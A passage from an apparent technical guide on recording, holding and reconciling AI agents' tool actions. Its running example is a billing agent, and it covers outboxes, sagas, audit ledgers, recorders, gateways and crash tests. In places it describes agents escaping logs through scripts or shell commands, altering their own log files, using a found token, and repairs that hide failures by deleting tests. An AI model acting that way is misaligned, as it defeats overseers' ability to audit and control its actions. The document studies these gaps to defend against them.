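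Such a mismatch is easy to create. If the first retry comes after one minute and each delay is twice the last, retry *n* comes 2ⁿ − 1 minutes after the original request. The tenth comes after about 17 hours and the eleventh after about 34, by which time a provider that keeps keys for 24 hours may have deleted the key. An outage can cause the same problem with far fewer retries. If the harness sends a charge on Friday at 17:00, crashes, and restarts on Monday at 9:00, 64 hours have passed. The intent record should therefore contain the time of the first attempt and the provider's retention period, and the harness should not retry after that period ends.

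If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe instructs the company to stop retrying, with either the old key or a new one. The company should look up the charge, inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard and read Stripe's event notifications. If the outcome is still unclear, it should contact Stripe's support before repeating the payment. Finding the right charge is much easier if the harness put the intent number in the charge's metadata, because several payments may have the same amount and date.

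Stripe also saves errors, so if the first request returned a 500, every later request with the same key returns the same 500. Stripe may reconcile the failed operation during incident recovery, but the saved reply does not change. The key still prevents a second charge, but the harness can never learn whether the first one went through by repeating the request. Li's second proposition assumes a service that returns the original outcome, so the harness cannot rely on it here and has to look up the charge. Some other providers run a payment again after an error, so the harness needs separate rules for each provider.

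### Restarting an agent from recorded outputs

After a crash, the harness has to settle the open call and continue the task. *Durable workflow engines* save the result of each step so that a long process can resume. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) explains how three of them, Temporal, DBOS and Restate, do this. The engine reruns the program from the beginning and supplies the saved result for each call that has already finished. It matches calls by their position in the sequence, so the program has to issue the same calls in the same order.

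An ordinary program repeats the same calls if its inputs are the same, but a language model may not. Suppose the billing agent looked up the invoice and charged the card before the crash. When asked again, the model might check for a discount before charging the card, and its second call would no longer match the history. Or it might get the VAT wrong in a different way and propose another amount, and the provider would reject the old idempotency key because the parameters had changed.

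The engine therefore has to save the model's outputs and reuse them. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each model response under a hash of the request and returns the stored response during a replay. In strict mode, the system stops with an error at the first event that differs from the log. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent by returning recorded model responses and tool results without contacting the model provider or running the tools. The model makes a new decision only where the recorded history ends. A prompt that includes the current time will have a different hash on replay, so the harness should store that time as well.

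Replay can repeat a call whose result was never recorded. Temporal's *Activity Definition* explains that if a step finishes but the process crashes before reporting it, the history does not contain the result, and Temporal runs the step again. It gives duplicate charges as a possible consequence and recommends idempotency keys. Google's *Durable AI agent with Gemini and Temporal* is less cautious. It says that Temporal saves every model call and tool call and that "no tool calls are incorrectly repeated."

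The suggested key combines the identifiers of the workflow run and the step, which stay the same across retries. But if an engineer restarts the failed task as a new run, the run identifier changes, and so does the key. A key from the intent record avoids this problem if the new run looks for the old intent first.

Balakrishnan and colleagues object that workflow engines expect developers to define the sequence of steps in advance, along with an action to compensate for each one, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The first part of the objection has become weaker because a workflow can be a loop that calls the model and runs whichever tool it selects. Temporal's *Durable AI* lists integrations with the agent kits of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others. The second part still applies because developers have to write the compensating actions, such as a refund procedure, themselves.

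Engineers also change the program between a crash and a restart. If they insert a fraud check before the charge, every later position in the history shifts. They can mark the new version as compatible, but *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* notes that the engine cannot check this.

### Services with neither keys nor read-back

Some services, such as the social platform in LIMBO, accept no key and offer no way to look up past actions. Frontier models duplicated fewer actions on that platform (13%) than on services without keys whose records they could read (28–31%). With nothing to check, they referred the problem to a human operator in 87% of episodes. On the other services, they trusted a list that did not yet show the request. LIMBO's operator could see whether the action had happened and always answered correctly when available, so a real company should expect a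 smaller benefit from referring problems to a person.

Even when a call seems impossible to verify, the harness may be able to attach its own identifier. The UT Austin lecture suggests setting the Message-ID of an email, or hiding a marker in the text of a pull request (a proposed code change). If the company can search its outgoing mail server or ask the recipient, it can use the identifier to check whether that particular email went out. The match has to be exact, because a search for "Receipt for invoice 2291" might find a copy that a colleague sent last week.

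If no identifier is possible, the harness has to choose between the risk of a missing action and the risk of a duplicate. Let *p* be the probability that the first request had no effect, *M* the cost of a missing action and *D* the cost of a duplicate. Sending again is the cheaper choice on average if

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*D*

Suppose a late payment costs the company 2 euros and a double charge costs 50 in refunds and complaints. The harness should then repeat the charge only if the probability that the first one failed is above 96%. A timeout alone can hardly justify that much confidence. For a receipt, a missing copy might cost 2 euros and a duplicate 20 cents, so a 10% chance that the first one failed is enough to justify sending another. A team can make this choice for each tool in advance and save it with the tool's settings.

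For a charge, the harness should send the request once and turn off automatic retries in every layer, including the connection library. It should then tell the agent that the outcome is unknown, without promising to check. Li found that such a promise can do harm. When a wrapper told GPT-6 Sol that it would verify any repeated request, the model asked the operator for help in 3% of late-request episodes, down from 12%. Its duplicate rate in those episodes rose from 50% to 71% because the wrapper could not detect requests in flight either.

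A person can then phone the provider, check the next bank statement or contact the customer. The answer and its source become the reconciled record. Until then, the harness should block further attempts to collect invoice 2291. Joshi found that some other harnesses are stricter and accept no new messages in a conversation until the user has acknowledged the interrupted work.

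## Holding irreversible actions until the whole task has been checked

When the agent asks to email the receipt for invoice 2291, the harness can hold the email until the agent has finished, then check the whole task and cancel the email if something is wrong. Nobody then has to find out whether a mistaken email arrived or write to the customer to correct it.

Checking the whole task also catches mistakes that checking each call separately would miss. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros for a trip. It books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 euros at the same time. Each booking fits the budget, but together they exceed it. The task aborts and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

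### Effect outboxes and transactional outboxes

An effect outbox stores irreversible actions. Like a transactional outbox, it can be an ordinary database table of messages waiting to go out, but each row is an action held until the whole task has been checked.

| | Transactional outbox | Effect outbox |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a row | The database has changed | The agent wants to do something |
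| Example | Invoice 2291 went from open to paid | Send this receipt to customer 881 |
| Can the harness cancel it? | No, the change has already happened | Yes, until it releases the action |
| A row that never leaves | A fault in the relay | Possibly the right outcome |

Once a check has approved the receipt, the decision to send it is committed. A relay can then deliver the row at least once, with an idempotency key, though the outcome may still be unknown. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes the transactional outbox as the closest equivalent in production use to its own way of holding irreversible actions.

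### Which actions can wait

Atomix, a runtime for agent tools from February 2026, sorts actions by whether a later action can undo them and whether the runtime can delay them:

| Class | During the task | If the task aborts | Billing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The tool runs at once | The runtime runs a compensating action | Charging the card, marking the invoice as paid |
| Bufferable | The runtime keeps the change in a private area | It discards the change | Saving the receipt as a local file |
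| Irreversible | The runtime holds the call | It cancels the call | Emailing the receipt |

An action's class depends on the service as well as the type of action. Mohammadi and colleagues list money transfers as irreversible, but treat payment services that accept idempotency keys much like reversible ones. They also have a variant for actions that cost money to undo, such as a hotel booking with a cancellation fee.

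An outbox cannot hold every irreversible action. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, therefore separates the effects it can hold from those that happen as soon as the tool runs. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), a design for cloud functions, has a useful test: a function can defer an action if it does not need the action's effect to compute its result. By this test, an agent can defer a confirmation email, but it cannot defer a charge if it has to know whether the card works.

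Tool descriptions rarely contain enough information to classify an action, so a team has to classify its tools itself. The MCP protocol lets a tool carry hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these hints do not directly specify which action would reverse the call, who may run it, what it costs or how long it remains possible. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools from the official MCP registry. Many carried the hints, but the hints could not fully express any of the properties that safe recovery requires.

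### Sagas and compensation

The usual method for reversible actions is the saga, proposed for databases in *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987). A long transaction holds database resources and delays shorter transactions. A saga splits it into a sequence of short transactions and lets other work run between them. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the partial result.

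The billing task as a saga would look like this:

| Step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 120.00 euros | Refund 120.00 euros | Two lines on the customer's statement, perhaps a fee |
| Mark invoice 2291 as paid | Mark it as open again | Two changes in the invoice's history |
| Email the receipt | None, only a correction | A customer who has read the receipt |

The receipt comes last because it is the only step the company can't compensate for. If the task fails after the second step, the harness reopens the invoice before refunding the charge, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Another agent could then charge the customer again while the invoice is open and the company still has the money, so the harness has to block new charges for the invoice until the refund is complete.

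A compensating action, such as a refund, is itself a tool call. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, a 2026 paper, stresses that compensation has its own permissions, dependencies and failures, and may not reverse every consequence. The refund therefore needs its own intent record and idempotency key.

Trofimov and Novikov describe two ways a compensation can go wrong even when it is executed correctly. In an *orphaned compensation*, the charge times out and the harness issues a refund without checking whether the charge went through, so the company may pay out 120.00 euros that it never received. A refund tool that itself checks for the charge avoids this. In a *phantom compensation*, the harness successfully withdraws an offer, but a supplier has already acted on it, and no compensating call can undo what the supplier did.

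A harness also has to determine which call will reverse an earlier one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for letting a language model choose the compensating operation and its inputs, because the model may invent them. *AtomicFaaS* instead uses a catalogue of rules. Each rule matches a call by its method and path, and fills in the reversing call with values from the recorded request and response. To refund the billing agent's charge, the harness needs the charge number, 77, which is in result record R-417.

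### Cordon: one transaction for the whole task

*Cordon*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, treats a whole agent task as one transaction. It intercepts each call just before the tool runs and then works as follows:

1. It applies local writes and deletions to a shadow copy of the files. The agent sees its own changes, but other programs do not.
2. It puts outward actions in the effect outbox, with their destination, content, authority and idempotency key.
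3. It gives every tool result an identifier and adds a link to a dependency graph whenever a later step uses that result.
4. At the end, it validates the graph, the staged files and the waiting actions together.
5. If they pass, it writes a commit manifest listing everything it is about to do, then moves the files into place and releases the actions.

The rule for committing a transaction *T* is

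commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*C*ₜ contains the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy at time *t*. *E* is the set of outward actions, all of which must still be waiting. *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse.

In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message to the team. Each step is routine, but the graph contains a path from the secret to the message, so Cordon can block the message even if the summary has changed the key so much that a text filter would not recognise it.

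The manifest and the other saved records determine what Cordon does after a crash:

| State at the crash | Recovery rule |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no evidence that anything ran | Abort automatically |
| Executing, with only some results saved | Ask a person, because nobody can tell how far the command got |
| Validating | Validate again |
| About to commit | Finish if the files still match the manifest, otherwise roll back |
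| Committed, aborted or rolled back | Leave the files alone and settle any unfinished outbox entries |
| Outbox entry waiting or cancelled | Leave it as it was |
| Outbox entry already sent | Do not send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed |

Cordon's developers tested it on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine types of defence with five types of risk. An unprotected agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45. Adapters modelled on existing defences, such as tool policies, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

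Cordon's developers built the workflows, using task patterns from existing benchmarks, and also wrote the adapters. The test therefore compares Cordon with their versions of other defences, on risks that Cordon is designed to detect. It is good evidence that checking the whole task reveals problems that single-call checks miss, but it doesn't show much about how Cordon would handle attacks written by other people. On two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks, the agent completed about as many with Cordon as without it.

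Cordon rolled back local files in a median of 4.17 milliseconds in 15 trials of five scripted failures. It left no stray changes, and the task could resume every time. Git's restore command took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, partly because it ignores files that Git does not track. None of the tasks could resume after it ran. These times apply only to local files, since refunding a charge takes as long as the payment provider needs.

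Arslan notes that Cordon's evidence about crashes consists of a rollback followed by a check that the task can continue. The recovery rules in the table still need tests that kill the process in each state.

### Atomix: waiting for earlier work to finish

Holding the receipt until one task has passed its checks may not be enough if two agents are working on the same invoice. Suppose a support agent is cancelling invoice 2291 while the billing agent is settling it. If the billing task commits first, the customer gets a receipt for an invoice that the support agent is about to cancel.

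Mohammadi and colleagues solve this in Atomix by separating the end of a task from its commit. While the task runs, Atomix records every resource that the agent reads or may change. When all calls have returned, the harness *seals* the transaction, and Atomix aborts it if there is any later attempt to add a resource or an action. The sealed transaction then waits until no earlier conflicting work can arrive.

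Each transaction has a number called an epoch, and each resource *r* has a *frontier*, a marker that only moves forward. A sealed transaction *T* can commit only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*)

where *e*(*T*) is the transaction's epoch and *R*(*T*) is the set of resources it has recorded. Suppose the support agent's epoch is 5 and the billing agent's is 7. The harness may move the frontier of invoice 2291 to 7 only when every transaction below 7 that touches the invoice has finished, so the billing transaction has to wait for the support agent. Tasks on other invoices do not.

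Atomix also stores the version of each resource that an agent reads. If the support agent commits the cancellation, the invoice's version changes. Atomix then aborts the billing transaction because it was based on old data, and retries it with the current invoice. Atomix never sends the held receipt, but it has to refund the charge, which has already run.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 simulated retail tasks with GPT-4.1, injecting faults into tool calls with a probability of 30%. They counted a task as a clean success only if it left no duplicates, stray effects or failed compensations. In a separate test with a real email sink, they aborted tasks for five different reasons and counted emails that should not have gone out:

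| Method | Clean success under heavy faults | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay: restore the saved state and run the calls again | 53% | 200 |
| Sagas | 7% | 400 |
| Try-confirm-cancel: reserve first, then confirm or cancel | 3% | 0 |
| Locks with a write-ahead log | 3% | 0 |
| No transactions | 0% | 500 |

Two other methods reached 3% and 7% clean success. Atomix and checkpoint replay differed by only one task, 17 against 16, and a larger comparison of 114 runs each at a 10% fault rate also ended in a statistical tie. Checkpoint replay is therefore a serious alternative for recovery, but it can send the same email again when it repeats the calls.

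Try-confirm-cancel and the locking method matched Atomix on emails but needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, respectively, compared with 17 for Atomix. Every method delivered all 500 valid emails. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote the alternatives themselves for a common test harness, so the figures do not measure commercial products.

### What counts as a valid commit

Atomix's waiting rule makes actions commit in a safe order but does not check whether they are valid. In one test, Atomix committed all 22 invalid actions until the researchers added a checking function, which blocked them all. A charge of 142.80 euros with VAT added twice would also pass unless the company supplied a rule against it.

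*Mnemosyne* builds its design around such rules. An agent can only propose an action, and a deterministic program admits it if it satisfies a declared set of constraints. The model's explanation may serve as evidence but cannot authorise anything. Mnemosyne also rejects a compensation that would remove the basis for a dependent action, and a repair that hides the problem it should fix. In one test, two simpler systems each accepted 20 repairs that hid the problem, for example by deleting a failing test. Mnemosyne accepted none of them and still admitted eight genuine repairs. The paper presents its tests as evidence that the program works as built, and states that the program cannot enforce a constraint nobody has declared.

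Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, use a less strict criterion. Their data-analysis agent works in cycles of exploring data, running code and validating the result. It commits a cycle if there are no execution errors, a language model finds no fault with the work, and a confidence test passes. For an output of *n* tokens (words or parts of words) with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the confidence is

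exp((log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A small model calculates the confidence for important pieces of code, with and without the evidence that the agent collected. If the evidence hardly changes the confidence, the code is probably not based on it, and the agent tries again. This agent scored 74.6% on a benchmark of 104 data tasks, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same underlying model.

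These tasks involve analysing files, so the result is not evidence that the method is safe for emails or payments. An auditor can rerun Mnemosyne's rules on the saved inputs and get the same verdict. To check a confidence test, the auditor would also need the scores, the thresholds and the exact model. Confidence tests may help find doubtful work, but a fixed rule is a better basis for deciding whether to release a charge.

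### When holding an action does not work

The billing agent needs to know whether the card works before it marks the invoice as paid, so the harness cannot hold the charge until the end. Trofimov and Novikov describe the more general case of an agent that negotiates for a user. The agent has to send an offer to learn the other side's reaction, so holding the offer would stop the negotiation. In these cases, the best available protection is to act early and compensate later.

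Card payments sometimes allow a compromise. If the provider can reserve money on a card and collect it later, the agent finds out at once whether the card works, and the harness can cancel the reservation if the check fails. This is a form of try-confirm-cancel. The check has to finish before the reservation expires.

Even when an action can wait, the agent needs some reply to continue. Atomix returns a placeholder acknowledging that the email is queued. An agent that takes this for success might add "receipt sent" to the invoice or tell the customer in a chat that the email is on its way. If the harness then cancels the email, these statements are false, and the chat message may be impossible to recall. The placeholder should mark the email as held and unsent, and the ledger should use a separate "held" state between "authorised" and "dispatched". Later steps that received the placeholder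 should link to it, so that the harness can find them in an abort. The mail provider may also reject the address when the harness releases the email. The agent may have finished by then, so a person or a new task has to deal with the failure.

Holding irreversible actions also depends on classifying tools correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately put the email tool in the wrong class, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. In another test, listing too few of the resources that a tool touches led to conflicting changes in 66 of 200 trials. Listing too many caused no violations, though it makes agents wait for each other unnecessarily. The cautious default is to treat an unclassified tool as irreversible until somebody has examined it. The receiving service can also hold actions. Railway's 48-hour delay for deletions, introduced after the PocketOS incident, protects customers even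 if a harness has classified the delete command as harmless.

Human approval takes time. In *Cordon*'s tests, approving every risky workflow raised the mean task time by 22.7%, from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks finished faster than with the unprotected agent, which made more model calls. The delay therefore depends mainly on how quickly somebody answers, and could last all weekend if a receipt needs approval on a Friday evening.

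An approval must also apply to the exact action the person saw. While preparing an experiment, Arslan found that Janus had attached approvals to an attempt instead of to the proposal. An approval for 100 could therefore count for a different proposal of 1,000,000. Janus had passed its own audit despite this fault. Cordon limits each approval to one transaction, action, destination and period.

Aborting a task after a failed check can cause a larger loss than completing it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that when a task includes irreversible steps, the system should let the user choose which loss to accept. In the travel example, completing the trip would have exceeded the budget by 100 euros, whereas aborting it wasted a 900-euro flight.

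### What an abort leaves in the ledger

Suppose the final check rejects the billing task because the customer had disputed invoice 2291 that morning. The ledger already contains the charge, I-417, and the invoice update, I-418. The harness adds these records:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| I-419 | Receipt to customer 881, held |
| R-419 | Cancelled before sending, invoice in dispute |
| I-420 | Reopen invoice 2291, compensates for I-418 |
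| R-420 | Invoice open, new charges blocked |
| I-421 | Refund 12000 cents on charge 77, compensates for I-417 |
| R-421 | Refund accepted |

The original records stay unchanged, so an investigator can see that the receipt was never sent, that the customer paid, and why the company soon refunded the money.

The four systems leave different traces:

| System | Record after an abort or rejection |
|---|---|
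| *Cordon* | A sealed audit record, the cancelled outbox entries and any action that had already left |
| Mohammadi and colleagues' Atomix | A tag for each action: clean, leaked, unresolved or partial-commit |
| *Mnemosyne* | The reason for a rejection, and compensations as new records beside the originals |
| Sun and colleagues' data agent | An execution trace, with failed attempts kept out of the agent's memory and working files |

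Atomix's tags are the most useful for deciding what to do next. "Clean" means compensation succeeded, and "leaked" means an irreversible action went out before the abort. "Unresolved" covers failed or missing compensations and costs such as cancellation fees. "Partial-commit" means the runtime released one irreversible action but could not complete another, for example if it emailed the receipt but the accounting service then rejected a notification. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no runtime can prevent this unless the services support a joint commit.

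The researchers made some compensations fail and compared the tags with what had happened. The tags were correct in all 600 trials at each failure rate. With tagging switched off, the runtime reported 36 of 600 transactions as clean although their compensation had failed.

Sun and colleagues remove failed attempts from the agent's memory. When they let failed steps update the memory and working files, the agent's score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. But an auditor needs a record of those attempts, because they may include a charge that went through. A billing harness should therefore clear them from the next prompt but keep them in the ledger.

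## Making sure no action escapes the ledger

The harness can record only the calls that pass through it. If the billing agent writes a short script that emails the receipt directly through the mail provider, the harness records that the agent ran a script, but the ledger has no entry for the email and no sign that one is missing.

### How an intact ledger can be incomplete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) constructs a teaching example about an agent that emails documents to people outside a company. The agent's log is signed, and each entry contains a hash of the one before, so an auditor can check whether entries were changed later. The check finds no changes, but the log contains three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that skips the log, the log may have dropped the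 entry, or an employee may have used the same account.

Consecutive record numbers reveal deleted records, which leave gaps, but not actions that never reached the recorder and so never got a number. Financial auditors therefore test separately for *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) and *completeness* (the records include every event).

Zhao proves that an agent's own records are not enough to establish that they are complete. In one possible history, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical and have valid signatures, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict on both histories, but "a person approved every email" is true only of the first. Disproving that claim takes less evidence, since one email from the agent with no match in a complete list of approvals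 is enough.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of the Agent Flight Recorder. They guarantee the integrity of the events it captures, but not that every event reaches it. The recorder links its events in batches, so an auditor can notice a missing batch. But if someone suppresses a single event before its batch closes, an auditor cannot detect this from the log alone.

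*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) proposes separate measures for missing records and poor records. The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity* is the share of required fields that an investigator can recover for each recorded action. If Zhao's agent sent all four emails but logged only three, its coverage is 75%, however detailed the entries are. An auditor needs the mail gateway's count to calculate this, because the log does not contain the total.

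A missing entry can also mean that the step never happened. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may resolve this ambiguity, though they consider it an open problem. For the billing agent, the harness could write "no approval needed" instead of leaving the approval field empty.

### Where to put the recorder

A company can record an agent's actions in several places:

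| Place | What it sees | What it misses | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's code, for example a logging line in each tool | Prompts, parameters and results | Tools without the line, and the effects of scripts and shell commands | A developer who leaves out the line, or an agent that can edit the code |
| The harness | Every tool call it runs, and the task behind it | What happens inside a command, and jobs that run after the task | The team that runs it, or an agent that can change its files |
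| A tool gateway, which is a separate program that forwards calls | The exact request, the credential and the reply | The agent's reasons, and calls that take another route | Its operators, or anyone who opens another route |
| The operating system | Processes, files and network connections, whichever program causes them | The purpose of an action, and changes inside a remote service | The machine's administrators |
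| The service acted upon | The changes it made | The agent's intention, and requests that never arrived | The service's provider |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares places to put controls that block unauthorised calls. Controls close to the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass than controls close to the resource, which often can identify only the credential holder. The same tradeoff should apply to recorders, because they also have to be on the path of a call to record it. A billing company therefore needs at least two records, one from the harness for the agent's intentions and one from the provider for the effects.

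Recording actions in the agent's own code is the easiest method to bypass. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out that a single shell command escapes it. Their system, *AgentSight*, observes the agent from the operating system using eBPF, a Linux technology for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the encryption library, where they are in plain text, and records processes, files and connections. It links each action to a model response using which process started which, matching text such as file names, and a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. In three coding workflows, this added an average of 2.9% to the running time.

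The time window and the process family tree both fail if the agent schedules a job for later. For example, the billing agent might schedule a script to send reminders every night. The harness records that the agent scheduled the script, but hours later the system's scheduler starts it as a process unrelated to the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) handles this by having the kernel label every file the agent writes and pass the label to any process that later opens or runs the file. An investigator can then trace the reminders back to the original exchange with the model. AgentLoupe added between 4.5% and 8% to the running time of three tasks. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread too far or go missing, so labels can guide an investigation but can't yet serve as proof.

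A recorder can also sit between the harness and the model. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate process to log every request the harness sends to the model and every reply. Comparing this outside log with the harness's own record reveals omissions, which are missing from the harness's record, and fabrications or rewrites, which appear only there. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the harness's record flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the outside log exposed all 28. But if the model replies that it sent an email, the log shows only that the model wrote this, not that the email was sent.

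#### K-Dense BYOK's observer

The research assistant K-Dense BYOK records provenance in its harness, using the same event stream that drives its interface. When a tool reads or edits a file, the call includes the file's name, so the application can record the link directly. A command that runs an analysis script doesn't list the files it uses, so the application compares the working folder before and after the command.

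Brueckner and colleagues label each link between a step and a file by the strength of the evidence. "Observed" means the application detected the link directly or by comparing the folder's contents. "Inferred" means a neighbouring step could have made the change. "Declared" means the only evidence is the model's output, and the application never upgrades this label. The application also marks steps where it reached a limit, such as 20,000 files in one comparison, so that readers don't mistake a partial record for a complete one.

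The recorder still misses some actions. If a command finishes before the recorder completes its first survey of the folder, the command's changes may go unrecorded. The recorder also misses rewrites that preserve a file's size and modification time. If a helper agent passes work to another helper, the main record omits the second helper's session. The log also omits steps run on rented cloud machines.

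The agent runs commands under the researcher's own user account, and the log is a text file in the project folder. A shell command could probably alter the log, even though the agent has no dedicated tool for editing it. Running the recorder under a separate user account or on a separate machine would prevent this.

#### A layer in front of the tools

Nian and colleagues argue for intercepting each action before it runs. Their main example is Aegis, a layer between the model's decision to call a tool and the tool's execution. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the tool, full arguments, output, time and decision. It supports 14 agent frameworks. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay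 is not a good reason to leave out such a layer.

Aegis also raised false alarms on about six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would trigger about 12 false alarms daily, which would give staff a reason to look for a way around it. Aegis records the immediate caller but not the full chain of delegation. A script that contacts a service directly would also bypass Aegis unless something else blocked the connection.

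### Separate credentials and a single route

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines *completeness by construction* to mean that no designated action can take effect before the recorder has committed its entry. Instructing an agent to log its own actions does not meet this definition, because a bug or a compromised operator can let an action take effect without an entry. The paper also requires each entry to name the agent or sub-agent that acted, so that work passed between agents stays in the record.

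The billing company can approach this standard by giving each component different permissions:

| Component | Access to the ledger | Access to the payment provider |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and any scripts it writes | None | None; the network lets them reach only the gateway |
| The harness | Can add records through the outbox, but not change or delete them | None |
| The gateway | Can look up intent records and add results | Holds the credential for charges |
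| The reconciliation program | Can read records and add its findings | Has a read-only credential |

To charge for invoice 2291, the harness saves intent record I-417 and sends its number to the gateway with the request. The gateway looks up the record, checks that the customer and amount match, and saves the dispatch mark. It attaches the credential and sends the request to the provider only after the mark is saved. It saves the provider's reply before passing it to the harness. If the harness has a bug and skips the intent record, the gateway refuses the charge.

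The network restriction is as important as the credential. A gateway would not have recorded the PocketOS deletion if the agent could still reach Railway directly with the token it had found.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar separation in a hosted agent service. The service originally kept the harness, the session log and the agent's working environment in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost, and code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials. In the new design, a vault holds the credentials for custom tools. A proxy receives each call with a session token, fetches the right credential and contacts the outside service, so the harness never has the credential. The session log is stored outside the harness, so a replacement harness can read it after a crash and continue.

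Limiting what a token can do is another safeguard, but Anthropic notes that it relies on assumptions about what a model cannot do with a limited token. Anthropic's *security and data* describes a stricter approach for agents in Slack. Each conversation thread runs in an isolated environment without credentials, and a proxy adds credentials to outgoing requests and blocks any request that matches no rule. These designs control how an agent reaches a tool, but a proxy guarantees a complete ledger only if it also blocks calls that have no saved intent.

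Someone still has to trust the gateway's operators. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the gateway matches a published version. They list this as future work and note that someone with a stolen attestation key could forge the proof.

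The gateway also needs narrow tools. If it offers a general command shell with internet access, its record may contain only a single command that makes fifty charges. The agent should also have its own account or credential at the provider, separate from those of employees. In Zhao's example, nobody can tell who sent the fourth email because the account is shared. This problem seems common. In a 2026 industry survey that Surapani and colleagues cite, only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a responsible person in all their environments.

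### Reconciling the ledger with the provider's list

Even with a single route, an employee can make a charge by hand or an engineer can leave an old credential active. The company should therefore regularly compare its ledger with the payment provider's own list:

1. **Set the scope.** Choose an account and a period, and list the kinds of effect to compare, such as charges and refunds. The period should have ended long enough ago for late requests to appear. A margin of a few minutes at both ends allows for differences between clocks.
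2. **Export both records.** The reconciliation program downloads the provider's list itself, without going through the agent or the harness. It checks that it has every page, since a truncated list would make real charges look missing.
3. **Match individual entries.** The program uses the intent number that the harness put in the charge's metadata, then compares the customer, amount, currency and account.
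4. **Search in both directions.** It looks for every ledger entry in the provider's list, then for every charge in the ledger.
5. **Sort the results and assign the open cases.** Each exception gets a responsible person and a deadline.

A day's comparison might produce these cases:

| Class | Ledger | Provider's list | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | I-417: 12000 cents, succeeded | Charge 77: 12000 cents, marked I-417 | None |
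| Effect without intent | No entry | Charge 83: 4500 cents, no intent number | Find the credential behind the charge and close the unrecorded route |
| Intent without effect | I-436: 8000 cents, succeeded | No charge | Check whether the harness used a test account, then why it recorded a success |
| Unknown | I-441: 6000 cents, no reply | No charge yet | Block further charges for the invoice and check again after the longest known delay |

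Some intents should have no effect, for example because the harness cancelled them or the provider refused them. The program can close these if the provider's list contains no charge for them. If two charges are marked I-417, one matches the intent and the other is an effect without its own intent. A charge of 120 cents marked I-417 is also an exception, because its amount differs from the intent's.

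Comparing totals is not enough, because errors can cancel out. If the ledger omits a real charge of 120.00 euros and includes a false charge for the same amount, the totals still agree.

When the program finds a charge without an intent, it should add a record labelled as a later discovery. It should not create the missing intent record, because that would suggest somebody had recorded a decision at the time. If the provider's list has a gap, the affected entries belong under "unknown". In another of Zhao's cases, an hour of approval records disappears in a storage migration, and Zhao considers it undecidable whether an email from that hour was approved, because the approval may have existed.

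Reconciliation covers only the systems the company compares. A charge through a forgotten second payment account would appear in neither list. Lookups are also hard to reconcile because they change nothing at the service, so the company may have to rely on the gateway's record for them. A firewall log of outgoing connections can help engineers find services missing from the comparison.

### Crash tests and acceptance criteria

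Engineers can test the whole arrangement with a stand-in payment provider that keeps its own list of charges. The stand-in should support idempotency keys and let the engineers control its replies. After each fault, they restart the system, let it settle and compare the ledger with the stand-in's list.

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The process dies | Kill the harness or gateway just before and just after it saves each state, and while it waits for a reply | After the restart, the call continues safely or becomes unknown |
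| A response disappears | Make the charge, then drop the reply | The harness retries with the same key, and the customer pays once |
| A response arrives twice | Send the same reply again | The ledger has one result, and later steps run once |
| The disk fills up | Fill it before the intent is saved and, in other trials, before the result is saved | No new charge leaves without an intent, and a charge already sent stays open |
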